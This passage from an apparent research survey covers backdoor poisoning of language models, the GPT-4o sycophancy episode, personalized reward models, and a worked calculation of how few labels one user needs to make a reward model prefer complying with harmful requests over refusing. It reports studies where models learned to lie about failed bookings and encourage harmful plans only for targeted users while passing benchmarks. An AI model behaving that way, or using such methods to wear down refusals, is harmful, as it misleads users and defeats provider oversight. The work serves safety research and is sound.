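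Souly and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion. Besides the pretraining runs described earlier, where 250 poisoned documents were enough but 100 were not, they poisoned models during fine-tuning, when developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

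They fitted a formula to these runs. With n training examples, of which k are poisoned, the attack's success rate is roughly

0.86 × n^(−0.86^k).

By this formula, an attacker aiming for an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. At any target rate, a hundredfold increase in the data raises the number needed by between three and four. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same results, so the small size of the increase is more reliable than the exact numbers.

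The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on how the developer trains the model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages in response to a trigger, and varied the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. The order of the data also mattered, because poisoned examples at the very start of fine-tuning lost most of their effect during the clean training that followed.

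Later results support the basic pattern but show limits to it. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For more complicated behavior planted in pretraining, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that at poisoning rates of 0.01% and below, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after later training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted preferences for particular answers and then tuned the models to follow instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the planted effect, while models more than ten times larger kept under 15%. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work by Souly and colleagues, said it was unclear whether the number would stay constant for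 larger models or more harmful behavior.

Souly and colleagues trained on written demonstrations, which show the model exactly what to produce, so their thresholds can't be read as numbers of thumbs up. But both they and Hillel and colleagues found that unrelated data dilutes poison very weakly.

### A few corrective examples

Training on data that directly contradicts the planted behavior weakens a backdoor far more. Souly and colleagues took two GPT-3.5 Turbo models that they had trained to answer in German when a trigger appeared, one with 90 poisoned examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. They then trained the models further on questions written in German and answered in English. This data stood in for safety training, with answering in German as the bad behavior. Fifty to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it, and after 100 the trigger worked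 less than 30% of the time. Similar training with 2,000 examples nearly eliminated the backdoor in a smaller open model that they had poisoned late in pretraining.

The corrective examples did not contain the trigger, so a developer could use them without knowing what the trigger was. In the Llama experiment, the researchers instead followed the poison with unrelated clean data, and the backdoor took about 100,000 examples to fade to near zero. The two tests used different models and planted different behavior, so the ratio between the numbers of examples needed is only suggestive. Souly and colleagues note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small set of weights, which may have made the GPT-3.5 backdoor easier to remove.

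Other users of a shared model may supply some of this correction without meaning to, by rating the same kind of reply honestly, but when a model learns from one person, the provider has to supply the corrective examples.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings can also change a shared model's behavior without an attacker. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Over the weekend it became clear that the updated model flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

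OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery.

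An added signal can do this even while the original one stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 2 points above a flattering one, user ratings favor the flattering one by 3 points, and the starting model is equally likely to give either. With β at 1 and no user signal, the best policy gives the candid reply 88% of the time. If the developer adds the user signal at half weight, the candid reply's lead shrinks to 0.5 points and the policy gives it 62% of the time. At full weight, the flattering reply leads by 1 point and the policy gives the candid one only 27% of the time. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights, but any system that adds reward signals together can reverse its preference in this way.

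OpenAI's tests missed the problem for reasons that would matter for personal models too. The offline evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the positive results. Measuring whether users are happy with a model can't reveal that it pleases them too much.

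The account is weaker as evidence about ratings in particular. OpenAI called it an early assessment, changed several things at once, and published no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs ratings. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and announced that users would soon be able to give "real-time feedback to directly influence their interactions" with ChatGPT.

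### Learning to treat a few users differently

Ratings can change how a shared model treats some users without changing how it treats others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, and the models learned to behave differently depending on what each user would rate highly. They started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and ran KTO in rounds. In each round, the current policy talked to simulated users, another language model rated the replies as the user would, and KTO updated the policy on those ratings.

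The researchers built four settings in which a bad reply could earn a good rating. In one, users asked for emotional support and said they wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to drugs. In another, the model had to book travel with a tool that failed, and users who couldn't see the error were happier if the model told them the booking had gone through. When every simulated user rewarded the bad behavior, the model learned it within a few rounds, and the behavior grew more extreme as training went on.

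This happened even though the starting model almost never behaved badly in most of the settings. KTO learned from slight differences between ordinary replies. Users rated slightly more encouraging replies higher, the next policy wrote more encouraging replies on average, and the ratings then favored the most encouraging of those. Repeated rounds thus loosen the limit described above, because the starting model doesn't have to produce the wanted reply if the policy can reach it through a series of small steps, each of which it sometimes takes by chance. Hillel and colleagues trained on one fixed batch of ratings, so their experiment doesn't measure this effect.

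Williams and colleagues then made most users in the emotional-support setting sensible, so that only a small minority rewarded harmful encouragement. The model also saw background information that differed between the two groups. When the minority was only 2% of users, the model still learned to identify them from context, encouraging their harmful plans and giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model did the same when the background information distinguished the groups by something other than gullibility.

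The other 98% of users rated the same kind of conversation honestly, but their ratings didn't protect the minority, because the model could satisfy both groups by behaving differently with each. A backdoored model similarly satisfies honest annotators on ordinary prompts and the attacker on triggered ones. Here the user's profile acts as the trigger, without anyone having to plant it. Williams and colleagues point out that users could exploit this on purpose, for instance through a chatbot's memory feature, by giving feedback that trains a model to behave harmfully only with people who share their profile.

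Standard tests largely missed the change. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed the same after training, and when only 2% of users rewarded the bad behavior, the difference from the original model vanished. Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies:

- They mixed general safety data into each round of training. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behavior in the emotional-support setting, though it did improve the model's benchmark scores.
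- They had a second language model remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This helped in some settings. In the travel setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of traveling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

The first result agrees with the evidence on dilution. General safety data covers many topics, so it contains few labels that oppose the bad ratings for one type of user in one type of conversation. The second result is more troubling for a provider that hopes to filter out bad ratings, because the model learned from the borderline cases that the filter let through.

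All the users in these experiments were simulated, and some of the ratings were deliberately unrealistic. The effect appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters as well as in Llama. Williams and colleagues studied a single model that served everyone and had to infer each user's type from context. They expected the effects to get worse in a system that trains a separate part of the model for each user, but they did not build one.

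## 2025–2026: reward models fitted to one person

Around the time Williams and colleagues ran their experiments, other researchers were building personal reward models. Some designs give one user's labels to a shared model as input, some use them to adjust a handful of weights, and others use them to train a full set of parameters for that user.

### A shared model that reads about the user

In the simplest design, everyone shares one reward model, and the system gives it information about the person along with the reply. That information can be a written profile, some of the user's earlier choices, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, compute the embedding from the user's own labels. Their method, VPL, works in three steps:

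1. A language model converts each prompt and reply that the user has compared into a list of numbers.
2. A small network, the encoder, combines the labeled pairs into an estimate of the user's embedding, along with a measure of how uncertain the estimate is.
3. The reward model takes a new reply together with an embedding drawn from that estimate, and outputs a score.

Poddar and colleagues train the encoder and the reward model together on many users' labels, using the Bradley–Terry loss and a penalty that keeps each estimate near a common starting point. Neither model needs further training for a new user. The user answers two to eight comparison questions, and the encoder computes their embedding from the answers.

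The researchers tested VPL on two simulated users, one who always preferred the more helpful reply and one who always preferred the more honest one, using only pairs of replies on which they disagreed. A shared reward model built on Llama 2 7B correctly predicted 47% of their choices, about as good as guessing, while VPL predicted 76%. With four kinds of user and a smaller model, the figures were 53% and 61%.

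Because VPL's parameters stay fixed, a user's labels can only select among tastes the model learned from other people. A user who rewards every compliant reply would presumably get scores close to those of the most similar users in the training data.

### A few weights over shared base rewards

Another design gives each user a few weights of their own. The system scores every reply with K base reward functions that all users share, then adds up the scores in proportions that suit the user:

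r_u(x, y) = w_u1 × φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK × φ_K(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, φ_k is one of the base reward functions and w_uk is user u's weight on it. One base function might favor short replies and another formal ones, but the functions are learned in training, and nobody decides in advance what each one measures.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) borrows this idea from collaborative ranking, which predicts a person's tastes from a few of their choices and the patterns in other people's. It learns the base functions and the weights together from one group of users. For each new user, it keeps the base functions fixed and fits only the weights, which can't be negative and must sum to one.

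Cai and colleagues use the same formula in Meta Reward Modeling, released in January 2026, but focus on the weights that every user starts from. A few labels can't move the weights far, so they look for starting weights that even a small adjustment can improve. During training, they adjust the weights on a tenth of each user's labels and test the result on the other nine-tenths. They then change the starting weights and the base functions so that the same small adjustment would have worked better. They put extra emphasis on users whose choices the model predicts badly.

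For a new user, the system takes one or a few steps of the form

w_u = w_0 − α × ∇L(w_0).

Here w_0 is the list of starting weights, L is the Bradley–Terry loss on the user's labels, ∇L is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. For a single label, the first step adds

α × (1 − p) × (φ_k(chosen) − φ_k(rejected))

to the weight on base function k, where p is the probability that the model gave to the user's choice. A weight therefore rises if its base function scored the chosen reply higher, and surprising labels move it most. In the experiments, the system took one step with α at 0.001 for the PRISM users. It had only two base functions, because adding more barely helped.

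A toy example shows how this could affect refusals. Suppose one base function scores refusing some request 2 points above complying, and another scores complying 1 point above refusing. With weights of 0.5 each, the refusal leads by 0.5 points. With 0.3 on the first function and 0.7 on the second, the compliant reply leads by 0.1. The user has changed only the weights, and each function still scores the replies as it did before.

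The same weights also apply to every prompt. If one base function gives high scores to both caveats on medical questions and refusals of dangerous requests, a user who gives low ratings to the caveats also lowers the score of the refusals, even if the user has never asked for anything dangerous.

LoRe limits this effect by restricting the weights. Its personal score is a weighted average of the base scores, so if every base function scores the refusal higher, no set of ratings can reverse the order. The formula that Cai and colleagues use has no such restriction. In principle a weight could fall below zero, and a base function that scores refusals higher would then count against them.

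### Separate parameters for each user

The most flexible design trains separate parameters for each user, often as an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. An adapter can learn a taste that no shared base function captures, but like any separate model for one person, it tends to memorize a new user's few labels. The provider also has to store an adapter for every user.

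Memorization is less of a problem for a user who is changing the model on purpose. If all their labels follow one simple rule, a model that overfits them may still learn that rule.

### Small gains on real users

These designs are all meant to learn from very few labels, but with real users, personalization has made little difference so far. Cai and colleagues compared the main methods on PRISM after dropping people with fewer than six conversations, which left 1,287 users with about six each. Half of the users were new to the model, and the researchers tested on half of each person's conversations. They repeated the comparison on summaries of Reddit posts, where 40 annotators had labeled far more pairs and each new user supplied 50 labels. Accuracy below is the share of test pairs that the model ranked as the user did.

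| Reward model | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, not personal | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| VPL | 64.3% | 67.6% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older embeddings | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.3% | 69.6% |

The embeddings in the table are a pretrained reward model's numerical representations of the replies. On PRISM, the best personal model was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the non-personal one. Part of this gain probably comes from newer embeddings, because the gap was only 0.5 points when both models appear to have used the same ones. VPL and LoRe did no better than the non-personal model.

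Bose and colleagues had reported a much larger benefit for LoRe on PRISM, 71.0% compared with 62.5% for a shared model, with fewer than four labels per user. The two results for LoRe differ by eight points, far more than any gain in the table, so it is hard to say how much personal weights help.

Some users were much harder to predict than others. The version of Meta Reward Modeling with the older embeddings was about 38% accurate for the worst-predicted tenth of new users, which is worse than guessing. Each person had only a few test conversations, so some of these low scores were probably due to bad luck.

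Other work finds that personal taste is hard to predict. The trained reward models in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalized replies, and even trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best general-purpose model was less than 76% accurate in every subject area.

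These small gains measure how much a sincere user's few labels help predict that user's other choices. Sincere users are inconsistent and often agree with the majority, so the gains could be small even if the personal part is easy to move. VPL's jump from 47% to 76% came from simulated users who followed one rule and disagreed on every test pair. Cai and colleagues predicted choices but did not train a policy on the scores, so their results don't show how much the replies would change. They suggest safety limits on the personal weights but did not enforce any.

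### Why a consistent rater should be easier to fit

A user who applies one rule without exception is probably easier to fit than a sincere one. This is an inference, because nobody in these experiments rated strategically, but simple arithmetic supports it. If a sincere user follows their usual taste three times out of four, there is about a 10% chance that most of their first five labels point the wrong way. A perfectly consistent rater's labels all point the right way, so each one adds evidence for the same rule.

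Poddar and colleagues tested something close to this by reversing some of new users' labels. VPL still beat the shared model with 25% of the labels reversed, but at 50% the labels carried no information about the user and the advantage disappeared. They didn't test labels that were cleaner than a sincere user's would be.

Some designs give consistent users more influence on purpose. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, argue that the estimate for a user who sticks to one style should carry less uncertainty than the estimate for a user who likes several. They keep the weighted sum but discount a predicted preference when the base functions disagree about it:

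P(A preferred to B) = σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the gap between the two replies' scores across the base functions, using the user's weights. With m at 1, the predicted probability is 73% when v is 0 and 65% when v is 4. If all of a user's weight is on one base function, v is 0 and there is no discount. A user who rates by a single fixed rule would tend toward that case.

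Cai and colleagues describe users with unique feedback, as well as those with inconsistent feedback, as the hardest to learn. If none of the base functions separates compliant replies from refusals, a determined user could rate with perfect consistency and still change the model very little, because it can't represent the rule behind the ratings. A personal adapter would be less constrained because it can learn its own features.

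### Training the policy on one user's reactions

Several systems from 2026 go beyond scoring and change what the model writes. Most of them learn from the user's next message instead of asking for ratings.

OpenClaw is an AI agent that carries out tasks on a person's own computer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, first released in March, train the language model behind the agent while the person uses it:

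1. A judge model reads the user's next message as a reaction to the previous reply and votes several times on whether the reply was good, bad or neither. The majority vote becomes the reward.
2. If the message contains a usable correction, the judge condenses it into a short hint. The system then computes how likely the policy would have been to choose each word of its reply if it had seen the hint.
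3. Training raises or lowers the probability of the whole reply according to the reward, and moves individual word choices toward the hinted version.

The system trains after every 16 replies it collects, without interrupting the user's work. To test it, Wang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter policy and had another language model play three users. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The users' opening messages never stated these preferences. The researchers counted the policy as adapted once its first reply satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions.

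The policy adapted in about 10 sessions on average when the three users trained one shared model, and in 15 when each user trained a separate one. Wang and colleagues suggest that joint training was faster because the three goals are related. Users with opposing goals would presumably slow one another down, as opposing labels do in a shared reward model.

For a single user, two tools that store notes about the user without changing the model's weights also took about 15 sessions. Training on the reward alone took 21 sessions, so a thumbs up or down without a comment would probably teach the policy more slowly than a written complaint. All three preferences concerned style, while safety tests of OpenClaw agents have covered refusals.

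Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, also released in March, do without the judge. After the user replies, they run the same policy again with that reply added to its input and compare two probabilities for each word that the policy originally wrote:

log P(word | conversation and follow-up) − log P(word | conversation).

Training makes a word more likely if adding the user's follow-up to the input raises the word's probability, and less likely if it lowers it. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The complaint makes the extra words less probable, so training discourages them. A follow-up on an unrelated subject barely changes the probabilities, so it has little effect on the policy.

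The researchers tested this on summaries with a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. After 50 interactions, the judge preferred the trained policy's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. The same language model played the user and judged the summaries, so these rates are probably higher than a real person's would be. In another run, the simulated user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, and the policy soon adapted.

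Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could exploit continual personalization to push a model toward unsafe behavior. They say their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals".

Written reactions partly avoid the limit that Hillel and colleagues faced, where ratings could reinforce only what the policy wrote, because users can specify in a complaint which words should have appeared instead. But in both systems the policy itself writes the corrected version, after seeing the complaint or a hint based on it. If the policy would still refuse at that point, the comparison does little to train it to comply.

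### Blending models and steering without training

Other systems personalize the policy without training anything for the individual user. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) starts from a library of expert models that the provider has already trained, each on a different reward. For summaries of radiology reports, the library has 29 experts. The paper's method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, begins with equal weights on the rewards and infers from a user's choices how much each one matters to them. It then averages the experts' adapters using the inferred weights to produce that user's own policy.

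With 100 comparisons, simulated users preferred their own blend to an equally weighted one in 92% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for short stories. Gains appeared after only 10 comparisons, when the method's estimates of the weights were hardly more certain than before it had seen any labels. A system can therefore start adapting its replies well before it has precise estimates of the user's preferences.

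Shen and colleagues kept a simulated user's choice only if it stayed the same when the two replies were shown in the opposite order. That makes their simulated users more consistent than real ones would be. One of the researchers did the only human check.

In the same experiments, Shen and colleagues used DPO to train a separate policy on each simulated user's 100 pairs. The users preferred its output to the blend's in all three tasks, with shares of 62%, 92% and 64%. With 500 pairs, DPO kept a clear lead only for image captions. A blend can only combine what the provider's experts have learned, while DPO can move the policy toward whatever the user chose. The first result suggests that 100 consistent labels are enough for useful per-user training, at least on these tasks.

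*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves every weight unchanged. For each past conversation, the method subtracts the policy's internal representation of its first reply from that of a reply the policy gave after the user asked for changes. The average of these differences over the user's conversations is a list of numbers called a steering vector, which the system adds to the policy's internal state whenever it answers that user.

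In tests with 40 simulated users, the best version raised an 8-billion-parameter model's Elo rating, a score computed from head-to-head comparisons, from 1364 to 1605. A gap of that size corresponds to winning about 80% of the time. Adding another user's vector or reversing the vector's direction worked less well, which suggests that the vector captures something about the particular person. Someone who repeatedly asked for fewer warnings would presumably get a vector pointing that way, without any ratings or training.

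### What consumer products do with ratings

These are research systems, and most of the policy experiments used simulated users. None of this work documents a consumer product that trains separate weights for each user on that user's ratings, though it doesn't rule one out. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that what users reveal in conversation is typically discarded. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, users' ratings helped train the shared model.

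If a product personalizes replies only through stored memories and custom instructions, a user's feedback changes the text given to the model but not its weights. The provider can search for, filter or delete a stored note such as "never add warnings". A change to a few weights serves the same purpose but contains no text to search, and a change caused by a dislike of caveats may look much like one caused by a taste for short answers.

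## How many labels one user needs: a worked calculation

Studies of sincere users measure how well a personal reward model predicts someone's taste, but they don't measure how many labels it takes to switch a model from preferring refusal of a harmful request to preferring compliance. A short calculation gives a rough answer. Its inputs are invented, so the exact counts matter less than which quantities they depend on.

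### From a safety margin to a number of labels

Take one harmful request and two possible replies, a refusal and a compliant answer. The shared reward model scores the refusal higher, by the safety margin m. The personal part of the model is a single weight, w, which multiplies a compliance feature, a number that measures how fully a reply does what the user asked. The compliant reply is higher than the refusal on that feature by d. In the personal reward model, the compliant reply's lead over the refusal is therefore

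Δr = w × d − m.

A new user starts with w at 0, so the refusal's score is higher by m. The two replies score equally when w reaches m/d.

When all the labels agree, w grows without limit unless something constrains it. A common constraint is a penalty on moving w away from its starting value. This is equivalent to assuming that users' weights follow a normal distribution centered on 0 with variance σ² (not the function σ(z) in the Bradley–Terry model). Choosing a small variance means assuming that people differ little in how much they value compliance, so it takes a lot of evidence to treat one user as an exception.

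Suppose the user compares the two replies n times and picks the compliant one every time. Let q be the probability that the model gives to that choice, which is σ(Δr). Training minimizes

loss = −n × log q + w² / (2σ²).

A small increase in w lowers the first term at a rate of n × d × (1 − q) and raises the second at a rate of w/σ². Training settles where the two rates match:

n × d × (1 − q) = w/σ².

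At parity q is 1/2 and w is m/d. Substituting these values gives

n = 2m / (σ²d²).

With a margin of 2 and both σ² and d at 1, the user needs 4 labels. Getting past parity takes many more, because each label surprises the model less than the one before. The same balance gives the count for any lead:

n = (m + Δr) × (1 + e^Δr) / (σ²d²).

The table shows rounded counts with d at 1.

| Margin m | Variance σ² | Labels for parity | Labels for a lead of 1 | Labels for a lead of 2 |
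|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 34 |
| 6 | 1 | 12 | 26 | 67 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 40 | 112 | 336 |

At a margin of m = 2, the shared model predicts that about one person in eight would choose the compliant reply, and at m = 6 about one in 400. The larger margin only triples the number of labels the user needs, because a label changes the model more when it contradicts a confident prediction. Cutting the variance σ² to a tenth multiplies that number by ten, so capping σ² is one possible safeguard. A system that stops after one small training step, as Meta Reward Modeling does, behaves much as if σ² were small. The feature gap d has the strongest effect, since doubling it cuts the number of labels to a quarter.

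This kind of count was worked out well before personal reward models existed. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) derives the smallest training set that a teacher who knows the learning algorithm can use to instill a particular model. For a penalized learner like this one, the number of examples is proportional to the strength of the penalty (here 1/σ²) and to the square of the target weight. The learner in that paper has no shared score to start from, and teaching it a weight of 2 with σ² at 1 takes 15 examples even if the teacher can design every comparison, and 17 if every pair has a d of 1.

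The user in the toy model reaches the same weight with 4 labels because the shared model confidently favors refusing. Each label for the compliant response contradicts the model's prediction, so it pushes w with a strength of at least 0.5 until the two responses score equally. Without the shared score in the loss, the push would have fallen to 0.12 by the time w reached 2. A personal part trained as a correction to the shared score is therefore easier to move than one trained separately and added afterward.

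If the margin is 0, a single label is enough, and if it is negative, the user needs none. Both cases are realistic. The reward models in *Let Them Down Easy!* that ranked full compliance first did so on 440 requests that look harmful but can be harmless in context. On a second set of requests, which look harmless, most of the reward models preferred full or partial compliance, but they preferred refusals once the user stated a malicious motive. The margin therefore depends on the model, the request and the stated reason. *Let Them Down Easy!* standardizes each model's scores, so its results show which reply scores highest but not by how much in the units the formula uses.

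There is some evidence that fewer than ten labels can move a personal reward model. In *P-GenRM* (2026), such a model predicted users' choices with 59.8% accuracy after one labeled pair per user, 64.6% after two and 72.7% after three. A fourth pair did not improve accuracy. But these choices reflected ordinary tastes, and predicting a taste may be much easier than overturning a safety margin.

### When other people's labels count too

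Now let other people label the same pair, with h of them choosing the refusal. Each refusal label pushes w down at a rate of d × q, so the balance becomes

n × d × (1 − q) − h × d × q = w/σ².

At parity q is 1/2, a label for either reply pushes equally hard, and the count is

n = h + 2m / (σ²d²).

The attacker has to match the opposing labels one for one, then add as many as they would have needed without them. Suppose 1,000 people have labeled a type of request, 880 for refusing and 120 for complying, and the reward model started with no preference. An attacker needs 760 more labels for complying to even the totals. With 100,000 labels in the same proportions, the attacker needs 76,000.

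Flipping an existing label is more efficient than adding a new one, because each flip removes an opposing label and adds a supporting one. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyzes flips for DPO with a simplified policy and proves that flipping a label changes the training push by a fixed amount, however far training has already moved the model. The same is true in the toy model. A label for complying pushes w up by d × (1 − q) and a label for refusing pushes it down by d × q, so swapping one for the other changes the push by exactly d, whatever q is.

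It follows that the number of flips can't be smaller than the pull of the honest data, measured at the attacker's target, divided by the most that one flip can contribute. In the toy model, if N honest labels all favor the refusal, parity takes

N/2 + m / (σ²d²)

flips. For the 42,537 harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, with m at 2 and σ² and d at 1, that is about 21,270 flips, and the margin accounts for only two of them. Real annotators aren't unanimous, but random flips still have to reach half the data before the two sides balance. This fits the finding by Pathmanathan and colleagues that flips without a trigger take 25% to 50% of the data.

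An attacker who can write new pairs faces a similar problem. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on how many pairs an attacker must add to impose a chosen policy. According to Yang and colleagues, that number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

Wrong labels also offset correct ones when the errors are random and less frequent. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average score gap between the chosen and rejected replies halved at 16% wrong labels for a model with 86 million parameters, and at 33% for one with 2 billion. The Bradley–Terry balance gives a figure in that range, 20%, if 88% of honest raters prefer the refusal.

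With 10% of the labels swapped, the share of pairs the smaller model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points. This accuracy figure misses most of the damage, because the gap between two responses' scores can shrink without changing their ranking until it reaches zero.

### A trigger, or a user's identity, removes the opposition

Other people's labels counter the attacker's only if they affect the same weight. Suppose the reward model can learn a separate weight for compliance when the prompt contains a trigger. Honest annotators never label prompts with the trigger, so their labels don't affect that weight. Then h is 0, and the attacker needs 2m/(σ²d²) labels regardless of the pool's size.

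This would explain why backdoors take a nearly constant number of examples, and experiments by Souly and colleagues support the explanation. Their fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B had equal numbers of examples that complied with a harmful request after the trigger and examples that refused one without it. If both kinds pushed on the same weight, the refusals would cancel the attacker's examples. But the backdoor worked, and the models mostly kept refusing when the trigger was absent or slightly different. These examples were demonstrations rather than preference labels, but the same reasoning applies to labels.

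Real attacks need more than four labels. Rando and Tramèr reversed a reward model's judgment on triggered prompts with 212 labels, the fewest in their results. If the margin was about 2, the formula implies σ²d² was at least 0.02 in their setup, so the bottom row of the table may be a better guide than the top one. Their attack also had to work across every kind of harmful request, while the toy model covers only one.

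In a personal reward model, the user's identity serves as the trigger. The weight w belongs to one account, and nobody else's labels update it. Other people still influence the outcome through m, and through σ² if the designer estimates it from how much users differ, but neither quantity grows with the number of people. Splits of 880 to 120 and 88,000 to 12,000 both give a margin of about 2. An attacker on the pooled model needs 760 extra labels in the smaller pool and 76,000 in the larger one. A user with their own weight needs four labels in both cases, under the assumptions of the table's top row.

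Users don't have to plant this trigger, because the account each prompt comes from already identifies them to the system. A provider testing the model from a fresh account, where w is still 0, wouldn't see the change. Nika and colleagues analyze a closely related case in theory, where the attacker supplies the entire dataset. The attacker then has no existing data to outweigh, so the difficulty depends mainly on how far the target policy is from the starting one and how strictly training penalizes the distance. Their attacker can also write the replies, unlike a user who only rates them.

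A shared model that sees a profile of each user falls somewhere in between. Everyone's labels train the same weights, but the model can learn to apply those labels differently depending on the profile. The 2% of users who were gullible in the experiments by Williams and colleagues had this kind of influence.

### How much of a flipped score reaches the replies

Even when the scores are equal, whether the user gets compliant replies depends on how often the policy writes them and on how the system uses the scores. Suppose that, before any personalization, the policy complies with the request with probability p = 0.1%.

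In best-of-N sampling, the user sees a compliant reply if at least one of the N drafts complies and the personal model scores it highest. If any compliant draft beats any refusal, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The chance that at least one draft complies is 1.6% with 16 drafts and 6% with 64. If the policy complies 5% of the time, 16 drafts raise that chance to 56%. Labels beyond parity hardly matter here because the selection uses only the order of the scores, so the limit is how often the policy complies on its own.

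Wu used corrupted reward models to pick the highest-scoring of 64 drafts that a language model had written for each of 200 prompts. When half the training labels had been swapped, a clean reward model scored the picks no better than random ones. The corrupted model's own scores for its picks still rose as it chose from more drafts. A provider that judged a personal reward model by that model's own scores could likewise see the scores rise steadily while the replies got worse.

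Training the policy against the scores can go much further. Under the exact solution described earlier, the odds of complying rather than refusing change by a factor of

e^(Δr/β).

Kusaka and colleagues start their analysis from the same solution. They note that adding a constant to the scores of all replies to a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, so only the lead Δr matters. When the scores are level, the factor is 1 and training doesn't change the policy, so the four labels that bring the scores level have no effect on the replies. The table uses m = 2 and σ² = d = 1.

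| Labels | Lead Δr | Compliance with β = 0.5 | Compliance with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 or less | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| 11 | 1 | 0.7% | 13% |
| 34 | 2 | 5% | 96% |

To make the policy comply half the time, the user needs about 17 labels if β is 0.2 and about 178 if it is 0.5. The provider sets β, which controls the strength of the reference anchor, and this choice can matter more than the size of the safety margin. The effects of training and repeated sampling also combine. A policy trained to comply 5% of the time and then sampled 16 times would show a compliant reply more than half the time.

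DPO is harder to predict because β also appears in the loss computed from the labels. Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller β weakens the effect of each flipped label, so reaching a fixed target may take more flips. In experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, however, a smaller β made poisoning easier. Theoretical results from Nika and colleagues suggest that the farther the target is from the starting policy, the more DPO tends to stay near the start compared with two-stage training. A policy that almost never complies would be far from a target that almost always does.

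The exact solution also assumes that training explores every possible reply, but neither training nor the user can reward a compliant reply that the policy never writes. If p is 0.1% and the system shows two independent drafts, only about one pair in 500 contains both a refusal and a compliant reply, so collecting the four labels needed for parity would take around 2,000 comparisons. At p = 5%, it would take about 42. In practice, most of a user's useful labels would have to come from milder requests, which the system sometimes grants and sometimes refuses.

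### What the toy model leaves out

The calculation assumes that labels on the harmful request itself move w. Labels on milder requests help only if the reward model uses the same compliance feature for both. If it does, and the shared model scores complying and refusing equally on the mild requests, about 17 labels there would overcome the harmful request's margin of 2 and make its two scores equal. If the shared model already scores complying with the mild requests 2 points higher, each label moves w less and the count rises to about 111. Actual models may not share features this fully. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only prompts about murder, the harmful behavior hardly spread to other topics, and a reward model that separates topics that well would need labels on each one.

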